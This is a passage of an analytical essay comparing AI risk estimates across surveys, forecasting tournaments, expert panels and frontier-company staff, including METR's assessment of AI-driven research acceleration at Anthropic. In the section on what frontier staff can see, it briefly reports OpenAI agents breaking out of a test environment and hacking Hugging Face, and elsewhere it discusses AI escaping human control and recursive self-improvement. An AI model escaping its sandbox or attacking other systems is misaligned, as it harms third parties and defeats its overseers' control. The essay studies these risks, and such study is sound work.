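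The event itself had a smaller effect. The mean risk estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% after about an hour of talk, discussion and questions. Kestin and Soares asked the same people twice, so they could separate the views people brought with them from the change that followed. Researchers usually survey staff at AI employers only once, when both selection into the job and the job itself could already have affected their answers.

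The Harvard survey also found no significant difference between the 25 people from academia and the 64 from elsewhere. These groups were small, and most of the people outside academia were not AI researchers. We might also expect this result if the event attracted worried people from every kind of workplace. A survey of such people could find similar estimates across employers even when their staffs as a whole disagree.

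## Expertise: whose knowledge bears on the question

Safety staff may give higher risk estimates than industry researchers because they know more about the danger. Industry researchers could reply that they know more about AI. Both could be right, because at least three kinds of expertise bear on the question:

- People who build AI systems learn how the systems work, what they can do and how quickly they are improving.
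- People who study catastrophic risk learn the arguments for and against expecting a disaster, such as whether a system with badly chosen goals would resist correction.
- People who practise forecasting on questions with known answers learn to turn incomplete evidence into accurate probabilities.

Few people combine technical knowledge of AI, familiarity with the arguments about catastrophe, and skill at forecasting. ESPAI's respondents do AI research in industry and academia, but Grace and colleagues point out that this does not make them experts in forecasting. Safety staff tend to know the arguments about catastrophe better, and some of them also build AI systems. No survey has selected respondents from either group for their skill at forecasting.

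Among ESPAI respondents, expertise in AI research made little difference to views on risk, if citations are a fair measure of expertise. Of those with at least 10,000 citations, 56% gave an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Researchers also disagree widely. In a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguists, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war this century, and 64% disagreed.

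### Time spent thinking about the risk

ESPAI respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median risk estimate of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little.

If thinking about AI risk makes people better at estimating it, the 9% deserves more weight. But when discussing a similar result, Grace and colleagues warn that people may think a lot about the subject because they are already concerned.

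A modest tendency of this kind could produce a large difference between medians. Suppose 500 researchers put the risk at 3%, another 500 put it at 15%, and nobody changes their mind. If 60% of the worried researchers read up on the subject but only 40% of the others do, the median is 15% among those who have and 3% among those who haven't. The means are much closer, at 10.2% and 7.8%. Grace and colleagues report only medians for this comparison.

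To find out whether knowledge changes estimates, researchers have to follow the same people as they learn. The Harvard event and Field's reading experiment did this over an hour or less, and the effects were small in both. Participants in a 2022 tournament had months to learn from one another.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. It involved experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of an earlier tournament, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

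Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups of their own type, so experts initially debated with other experts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Most of the experts studied these risks at universities, research laboratories or think tanks, so the AI experts were not a random sample of people who build AI.

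The table shows each group's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, as Grace and colleagues report it. The last column shows how much the median might plausibly vary with a different sample of similar people.

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
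| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', but their intervals overlap, so the true ratio could be much smaller. The general existential risk experts, who probably knew the arguments best, gave the highest median. There were only 15 of them, but their interval lies entirely above the superforecasters'.

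Experts on nuclear and biological risks gave a median close to the AI experts'. Technical knowledge of AI is therefore unlikely to be the main reason experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters. Perhaps experts on any kind of catastrophe are used to thinking about worst cases, or chose their field because they were already worried. Superforecasters' experience with short-term questions may also make them too confident that things will stay much as they are.

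The groups disagreed about overall extinction risk as well as AI. Experts gave a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and superforecasters gave 1%, according to Ezra Karger, who led the study, in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

AI experts also gave a higher median probability than superforecasters, 12% versus 2.1%, for an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*. Dividing the extinction medians by these figures gives 25% for AI experts and 18% for superforecasters. This is only a rough guide to what individuals believed, but it suggests that the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about whether such a catastrophe would kill everybody.

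Months of debate did little to bring superforecasters and experts together, although they exchanged millions of words and the organisers rewarded them for persuading one another. If the gap had been due mainly to different information, we would expect it to have shrunk as people shared what they knew. The two groups therefore probably differed more in how they weighed the arguments than in which ones they had heard.

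To examine this disagreement more closely, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views for a follow-up study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The concerned participants, all domain experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so it is hard to argue that these sceptics hadn't studied the case for concern. However, the study deliberately recruited people who disagreed, so the gap between the two sides is not a fair measure of the gap between superforecasters and experts in general.

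### Accuracy on short-term questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had an answer by then. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate, so these results don't give us a reason to trust one group's estimates of extinction risk over the other's. On average, neither group did better than a simple rule that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend.

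The experts did do better on AI. The next table gives the probability each group assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

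Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On average, the experts gave the four results a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%, a difference of only a factor of 2.5. All four results depended on the same rapid progress in AI, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. If they had been independent, we could multiply each group's probabilities together, and the experts' product would be about 65 times the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

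The experts' advantage may have come from optimism about progress in their own fields rather than from knowledge of AI. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters in climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate. For 2024, they predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. If experts tend to be optimistic in this way, their forecasts will be more accurate when progress is fast than when it is slow.

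AI researchers also seem to have been too cautious in their forecasts. Grace and colleagues report that ESPAI's respondents in 2023 expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946, though the conjecture is not a Millennium Prize problem.

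Someone who underestimates AI progress may also underestimate the risk of extinction, but this can explain only part of the gap in the tournament. We can write the risk as

chance of extinction = chance that very capable AI exists by 2100 × chance that it then causes extinction by 2100

Suppose a superforecaster puts the first chance at 50% and the second at 0.76%, for an overall estimate of 0.38%. Learning that very capable AI is certain to arrive would only double that estimate, to 0.76%. To reach the AI experts' 3% in this way, the superforecaster would have to start with a first chance of less than 13%. Faster progress could also raise the second chance, though, by leaving less time to make AI safe.

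Participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, so the results also give no reason to prefer high or low estimates. More informative results may come in 2030, when the next set of questions will have answers.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to ask a fixed group for regular forecasts about AI. At launch it had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twenty of the people from industry worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also includes superforecasters and members of the public.

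In the first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the categories of expert. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of categories, 32 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 20, so a few of the differences may be real. But the comparisons involve the same people and many related questions, so false differences are likely to occur together, and chance could also explain the excess.

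The panel could also miss modest differences, because for two groups of 76 people, the margin of error on the difference between their averages is about a third of a standard deviation.

These surveys covered AI's progress and use, such as the share of working hours that AI would assist by 2030, but not extinction. The results are evidence that industry experts and other experts expected similar progress, but the two groups could still disagree about how dangerous that progress would be.

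Forecasts differed far more between individual experts than between categories of experts. About half of the variation came from differences between individuals, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Knowing where someone works would therefore help little in predicting their forecasts of AI progress.

LEAP surveyed experts on catastrophic risk from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their median estimate of the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

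| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the table, the risk by 2050 or 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. Two groups could therefore give quite different risk estimates simply because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Suppose both accept the table's figures for 2100 and consider only these two scenarios. A group that gives rapid progress a 25% chance would put the risk at 4%, and one that gives it a 75% chance would put it at 8%.

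Respondents to the survey also estimated the chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk in the 2022 tournament therefore probably did not come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

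The institute's summary compares experts with superforecasters and the public, but not industry experts with other experts. The small differences in LEAP's earlier surveys don't show whether experts in different categories also agree about catastrophic risk.

### The dispute over LEAP's question on rapid progress

LEAP's first report originally said that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario. The experts had been asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose that scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, not how likely the scenario was.

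The difference matters because a panelist's answer also depends on how they expect other people to vote, as the blogger titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, they expect 90% of the panel to choose it, and if it doesn't, they expect 10% to choose it anyway. Their best forecast of the vote is then

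0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

A panelist who expected the votes to split evenly among the survey's three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid) whatever happened would answer about 33%, even if they thought rapid progress almost impossible. Some respondents probably misread the question and gave their own probability, and at least one later said they had done this. It is therefore unclear what the 23% measures.

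Bouchard, who first criticised the question, also objected that even the slow scenario was extremely ambitious. Someone who expected less progress still had to predict how people would vote among three scenarios that all assumed more.

The institute corrected the report's wording but defended the question, because researchers can count the panel's votes in 2030 and score the forecasts even if people still disagree about whether progress was rapid. Karger also argued that the problem had no large effect on the report's main findings. That seems right for the comparisons between categories of expert, which used many other questions.

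The problem matters more when combining the 2026 forecasts into a single estimate, because that requires a probability of rapid progress. The effect may still be small. If a panelist with the same expectations about the votes as in the example answered 23%, their own probability of rapid progress would be about 16%. In an estimate that uses only the slow and rapid scenarios, replacing 23% with 16% would lower the estimated risk of catastrophe by 2100 from 3.8% to 3.3%.

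### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's ratings and reasons. The study ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. Assuming no additional measures to reduce AI risks, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at designing weapons, the average estimate was 21.5%.

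The study reports these answers only in aggregate, so it does not compare experts in industry with those elsewhere. Its results by sector concern the parts of the economy that AI might harm, not where the experts work.

The definition of catastrophic harm was also much broader than extinction. It included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and similarly large damage to things such as democracy or privacy. An expert who gives a 20% chance of a $100 billion loss could still think extinction very unlikely.

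### Deferring to the group that knows most

Deferring to the group that knows most can settle a disagreement about risk if the different kinds of expertise support similar estimates, or if one kind is clearly more important. In the tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.38%, AI experts at 3%, and general existential risk experts at 4.75%.

Superforecasters were chosen for their accuracy on other questions, which is an advantage because their views on AI played no part in the selection. But those questions were mainly about short-term geopolitics, and superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did.

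Existential risk experts know the arguments in more detail, but people who find those arguments weak are less likely to make a career of studying them. The experts' high estimates may therefore reflect who enters the field as well as what they know.

AI researchers understand the technology best, but the chance of a disaster also depends on how companies and governments respond to warning signs. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers may lack expertise in such non-technical factors or general skill at forecasting.

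Averaging the groups' estimates does not avoid the problem. The ordinary mean of the tournament's three figures is 2.7%, but the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 1.8%. Both methods give the groups equal weight, and the tournament's results so far provide little evidence for or against that.

It would be better to divide the question into parts. AI researchers could estimate when AI will reach particular capabilities, and risk specialists could estimate how likely such systems are to escape human control. Superforecasters could estimate how often governments act on early warnings, and check that the probabilities are consistent. LEAP's separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress partly do this, though each panelist still answers every part.

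Deferring to experts has a further problem in a comparison between employers, because a respondent's employer is a poor guide to their expertise. Some safety organisations employ engineers who train models, and some companies employ people who have studied catastrophic risk for years. A survey could instead ask about respondents' experience of building AI and what they knew about AI risk before taking their current job, and give them a short forecasting test. If safety staff and industry researchers with equally good forecasting scores still gave risk estimates that differed by 20 percentage points, forecasting skill would be unlikely to explain the gap.

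## Access to unreleased systems: the views of frontier company staff

Researchers with the same training and forecasting skill can still disagree about AI risk if some of them have seen systems that the others haven't. Staff at frontier companies have far more first-hand access to unreleased AI systems and unpublished results than academics or the rest of industry, so their risk estimates could differ from other people's even if nobody is biased.

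There are hardly any published figures for AI risk estimates by frontier company staff. Bensinger's 2021 survey had six respondents from OpenAI, and ESPAI does not separate frontier staff from other industry researchers. Most of what we know about their views comes from interviews, a company survey about AI's capabilities, and public statements.

### What frontier staff can see

Frontier staff use new models before anyone else. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 (Field, Douglas and Krueger, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). According to The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was holding back a model more powerful than the one it had just launched.

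Staff can also learn of incidents that their company has not made public, some of which come out later. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and public alarm about AI grew afterwards. Outsiders cannot tell how many smaller failures companies have kept private.

Companies can also measure how much AI speeds up their own research. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. More code does not necessarily mean faster progress, but the company's staff can compare this figure with other internal data.

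Exposure may become more unequal. Field and colleagues asked researchers whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. The rest thought it would depend on the company or the government. (The abstract gives a higher count, 17 of 25, for a similar expectation, and does not explain the difference.)

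### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Assessments of AI progress can depend heavily on evidence that outsiders never see. In a recent example, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the project.

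METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

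Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Even the researchers at METR and Anthropic who saw all the evidence remained very uncertain about how to combine it.

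Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives a rough idea of what outsiders were missing. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2, so a reader could reasonably have guessed 1.3 or 1.5. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

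Neither document gives a probability of extinction. Access to unreleased systems could raise a person's risk estimate or lower it, since signs of faster progress may be worrying but other internal evidence can be reassuring. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, though it thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

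Access to unreleased systems also does not guarantee accurate judgments. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of staff about their use of AI models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's previous research had shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

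Staff impressions of speed are still in circulation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. She estimated the speed-up separately, from METR's public conclusion:

1. If overall progress has doubled and computing power has grown no faster than before, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2 to 3 times.
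2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, the speed-up in algorithms is the square root of the speed-up in labour.
3. Labour must then be 2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times as productive.
4. Useful ideas become harder to find as research advances, so the current figure must be higher still, perhaps about 10.

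The result is close to the staff's figure of 12 but supports it only weakly. Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower than 10, and a smaller increase would be enough if labour mattered more than experiments.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

In an earlier survey, Field compared safety staff with academics and industry researchers. In August and September 2025, a team including Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed researchers about AI that automates AI research. The team invited 182 people, and 25 (14%) agreed to take part.

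| Affiliation | People interviewed |
|---|---|
| Frontier company | 7 |
| Formerly at a frontier company | 4 |
| Academia | 9 |
| Other industry | 3 |
| Nonprofit organisation | 2 |

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 18 interviews, people said it would make other risks worse, because faster progress would bring every other danger sooner. Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

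These people were much more likely than a typical researcher to take the idea seriously. The team found some of them by searching for papers using terms such as "intelligence explosion", and others at workshops on subjects such as self-improving models. Ten came through recommendations or through contacts made at MATS, an AI safety training programme that funded the study. The team did look for critics as well as supporters.

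The "20 of 25" result is also a ranking of risks, so we cannot convert it into a typical risk estimate. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% could still think that automated research is the main reason it isn't zero.

Frontier staff and academics differed most on how hard it would be to automate AI research. Most frontier staff saw a fairly clear path from existing systems to automated research. Academics held a wider range of views, and several expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Most of the people who expressed little concern about automated research, but did not rule it out, were academics.

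However, since only five people did not name automated research among the most severe and urgent risks, at least four of the nine academics did. In the most extreme case, all seven frontier staff and only four academics named it. If the two groups had the same views, chance would produce a split that lopsided about 3% of the time. The figure would be about 7% if one of the five who did not name it belonged to neither group.

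The method may also have exaggerated the divide. The team gave each transcript to the language model Claude to sort people into categories for its charts. Its example prompt includes the kind of organisation the person worked for. A human or an AI system that knows a speaker works at a frontier company might read an ambiguous answer as more confident. It would have been better to hide the employer and have a second person code the transcripts independently.

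Some interviewees thought exposure explained the divide. One former frontier researcher attributed it largely to first-hand experience of how fast AI had improved and of seeing earlier objections proved wrong. Others pointed to cultural differences. Frontier staff said their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improving AI, while one academic said that raising it at a university could make a person look like a "crackpot". If academics do face this stigma, they may be more worried than they admit.

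Geography could also explain part of the difference. A professor from China reported widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion, and several people described similar attitudes in Europe. If more of the academics came from these places, the divide would partly be between Silicon Valley and everywhere else.

### Anthropic's surveys of staff and the public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, is a much larger comparison, though it compares the company's staff with members of the US public. Both groups answered mostly the same questions, and 91% of responding staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

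A Korean summary, Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the method. The company polled 1,334 staff from every department between 9 and 12 August 2026. Morning Consult, a polling firm, surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel between 11 and 23 August and weighted the answers to match the US population. Staff could only skip a question, while the public could also answer "don't know", which 12 to 21% did, depending on the question.

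Sacher and colleagues left out the "don't know" answers, which makes the public look more confident. If 12 to 21% of the public answered "don't know" to the Nobel question, only 31 to 34% of all respondents said that AI would reach this level by 2030. The gap would then be larger, but some of it would be due to uncertainty about the answer.

Company staff and the public largely agreed on what AI could already do. If staff differ from the public mainly because they have seen more capable models, we would expect them to rate AI's present abilities higher too. Perhaps staff had the same kinds of systems in mind as the public but could better see how quickly those systems were improving. Or perhaps they were already more optimistic about the future when they joined.

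Staff did report much larger benefits from using AI. Among people who use it at work, 59% of staff said that AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults. More than half of staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four-fifths of the work they do now, compared with 5% of US workers. Differences between jobs probably explain some of the gap, because AI may help a programmer more than a nurse.

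The report's interpretation is that staff and the public have had different experiences of AI but have similar theories of how it affects jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong. This supports the interpretation for unemployment, but doesn't show whether staff expected more from AI because of their experience or their prior beliefs.

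These surveys measured expectations about AI capability, not risk. Two people who are certain that AI will make Nobel-level discoveries by 2030 could still disagree about the chance of extinction, with one putting it at 0.1% and the other at 50%. The surveys also compared staff in every department, from research to sales, with the general public. Other machine learning researchers might well give answers much closer to those of Anthropic's staff, so the 52-point difference does not show how much researchers' answers differ by employer.

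### Public statements and resignations

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, warning of a real risk that AI's capabilities could grow beyond people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research if necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so concern extends beyond junior staff and safety teams.

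The number of signatures cannot show how common the concern is, because the statement does not include the number of people who had the chance to sign. The share who signed would be 12% of 10,000 people or about 1% of 100,000. Signatories also did not have to give a probability. In their comments, Leo Gao of OpenAI described slowing down as necessary for survival, while Laura Weidinger of Google wrote about governance and the public interest.

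People who did not sign could hold almost any view, so two companies with the same number of signatures can have very different average risk estimates. Suppose each company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 sign, and every signatory puts the risk at 20%. At one company, the other 900 put it at 1%, so the average is 2.9%. At the other, the remaining 900 also put it at 20% but think the statement is too weak or don't want the US government involved, so the average is 20%.

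Some people might think the statement too weak. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that companies doing something very dangerous should "just slow down", and that they exaggerate how much this depends on coordinating with rivals. Someone with that view could be very worried and still refuse to sign a request for better ways to coordinate.

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, he accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. He said that Anthropic was racing to build self-improving superintelligence because it believed it was the only responsible company (Chivers 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*). Chivers also reports that Christiano and other prominent researchers publicly supported the warning a day later.

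Later that month, the safety nonprofit Palisade Research released filmed statements by current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The staff said their concern was sincere and not marketing. Palisade sought people who wanted to share their worries publicly, so the films cannot show what other staff at the companies thought.

Neel Nanda's estimate of at least 10%, which he gave in one of these films, is common even among researchers without his access. In ESPAI 2023, an anonymous survey, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more to the general wording of the extinction question.

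Evidence from resignations has a similar problem. Researchers who become more worried after joining a company may leave and explain why, while those who become less worried will probably stay, and their change of mind won't be reported in the news. We would therefore hear mostly about increases in concern even if decreases were just as common.

### What exposure predicts

If access to unreleased systems shapes risk estimates, frontier company staff should give different estimates from other industry researchers, who also work for companies but mostly lack that access. Outsiders' estimates should also move towards those of frontier staff once companies release the systems or publish the evidence. ESPAI found equal medians for industry and academia, but this result doesn't test either prediction because so few of its industry respondents are likely to work at frontier companies.

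We can estimate how large a gap a delay in access would produce. Let *f*(*t*) be the average estimate of frontier staff at time *t*, and let *L* be the time between staff seeing a system and the company releasing it. If outsiders draw the same conclusions from a system as soon as they can use it, their average is *f*(*t* − *L*), so

gap = *f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − *L*)

If *L* is six months, as it was for GPT-4, and staff raise their estimates by 4 percentage points a year, the gap is only 2 points. For a gap of 20 points, staff would have to raise their estimates by 20 points in six months. A delay can therefore explain a large, lasting gap only if staff keep raising their estimates very quickly. Otherwise, staff must have evidence that never becomes public, or differ from outsiders for some other reason.

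The interviews are consistent with a difference in views between frontier company staff and the rest of industry. Most frontier company staff thought the path to automated AI research was clear, while most interviewees from other companies and nonprofits expected major obstacles. But only three interviewees came from other companies, and the question was about progress, not extinction.

There is also some sign that outsiders' views are moving towards those of frontier staff. When Morning Consult repeated its survey with 7,613 US adults in late September 2026, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. This was the largest change on any question, so it exaggerates how much opinion moved overall. The economic growth implied by the median person's answers rose only from 5.4% to 5.6% a year. The public had heard a month of warnings from AI companies' staff,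 which may have influenced them more than any new system did.

METR's conclusions influenced some outsiders who had not seen the redacted evidence. Cotra called the report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the report led many people to expect advanced AI sooner. These readers already followed AI risk closely, and Cotra had particular reason to trust her colleagues. Researchers who know neither METR nor Anthropic might want to see the evidence first.

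In an older comparison, the mean probability that ESPAI respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, although OpenAI released GPT-4 between the two rounds. The 2023 round recruited from more venues, which may account for some of the fall. Frontier staff might also have been less worried than other researchers at the time. If their access to unreleased systems explained that difference, other researchers' concern would be expected to fall once they could use GPT-4 too.

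### Other explanations for the same views

Frontier company staff could also hold different views from other researchers because of the kind of people who take these jobs, or because they gain from making AI sound powerful. The table shows what we would expect to find if each explanation were the only one.

| Possible finding | Exposure | Job selection | Gains from making AI sound powerful |
|---|---|---|---|
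| Frontier staff differ from other industry researchers | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Recruits already differ before they start | Not expected | Expected | Not expected |
| Outsiders move towards staff's views after a release | Expected | Not expected | Only if publicity persuades them |
| Visitors with access but no stake come to agree with staff | Expected | Not expected | Not expected |
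| People who leave soon return to outsiders' views | Not expected | Not expected | Expected |

A difference between frontier staff and other industry researchers fits all three explanations, so the interviews cannot distinguish between them. Some interviewees said that "deep believers" in advanced AI often leave academia for frontier companies, which would be job selection. Joe Carlsmith writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he had worked on AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy since 2019 before he moved to Anthropic. If Anthropic surveyed its staff now, the views he formed before he arrived would count towards the company's average.

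People who have left frontier companies could provide a better test, because they have had access to unreleased systems but no longer depend on the company for a salary. The four former staff in the interviews had mixed views on how clear the path to automated research was, but four people are too few to rule out any of the explanations in the table. Some former staff may also own shares in their old company, and their knowledge of its models goes out of date.

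Anthropic's redactions count only slightly against the idea that the company simply wants AI to sound powerful. It withheld evidence of rapid progress and gave a cautious figure in its public report in August, but a company can protect its trade secrets and still benefit from an impressive headline.

METR's visit to Anthropic is the closest thing so far to a test of whether access to internal evidence changes people's views. METR's staff had that access without working for Anthropic or taking its money, and they came to believe that progress had roughly doubled. However, METR did not publish what its staff believed before the visit, and people who choose to work at METR may already have expected rapid progress.

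With little extra work, METR could use future visits to test whether access to unreleased systems changes risk estimates. It could ask its staff for their estimates before some of them enter a company and again afterwards, and compare the changes with those of colleagues who saw only the public report. Both groups would have the same employer, so a difference in how much they changed their minds would be hard to attribute to job selection or pay. Each visit involves only a few people, so METR would have to combine results from several visits to detect a small or moderate effect.

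## Incentives, and how a survey could detect their effect

An employer can affect what a researcher stands to gain as well as what they learn. The table lists the main ways money, careers or loyalty could change a risk estimate.

| Group | Possible incentive | Effect on risk estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Protecting the value of their shares and avoiding regulation | Lower |
| Company staff | Attracting investment by making AI seem powerful | Higher, if power suggests danger |
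| Safety staff | Keeping funders convinced that their work is needed | Higher |
| Academics | Keeping grants from AI companies | Lower |
| Academics | Resentment of companies' lead in AI research | Higher if they call companies reckless, lower if they dismiss companies' claims as hype |

For example, if company staff play down risk to protect their shares, they would give higher estimates with the same knowledge but no shares. One person can have several of these incentives, and their effects may cancel out.

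AI companies have a motive to make AI seem powerful. In ten of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, people mentioned financial pressure as a reason for companies to release their best models. A start-up founder said that AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, which depends on managing investors' expectations and showing revenue growth. But an employee who wanted to impress investors might well describe AI as both powerful and safe. We therefore expect this incentive to raise forecasts of AI's abilities more than risk estimates.

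Forecasts by Anthropic's staff fit this expectation. On average, they thought AI would be able to do the work that takes up 75% of their working hours by 2030, compared with 28% among employed US adults, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*. The median employee's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 17.1% in 2030, about three times the figure for the public. However, staff might have given the same answers because they had seen better models.

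### Changed beliefs and changed answers

An incentive can change what people believe, or only what they say. Let *u* be the estimate a person would reach with the same knowledge but no incentive, *p* the person's private estimate, and *r* the estimate they report. Then

incentive effect = *r* − *u* = (*p* − *u*) + (*r* − *p*)

Suppose a company researcher would put the risk at 15% if they owned no shares in the company. Owning shares makes reassuring arguments more attractive, so the researcher privately believes 10%, then answers 6% in case the employer finds out. Incentives have lowered the answer by 9 points, 5 by changing what the researcher believes and 4 by changing what they report. A perfectly anonymous survey would raise the answer only to 10%.

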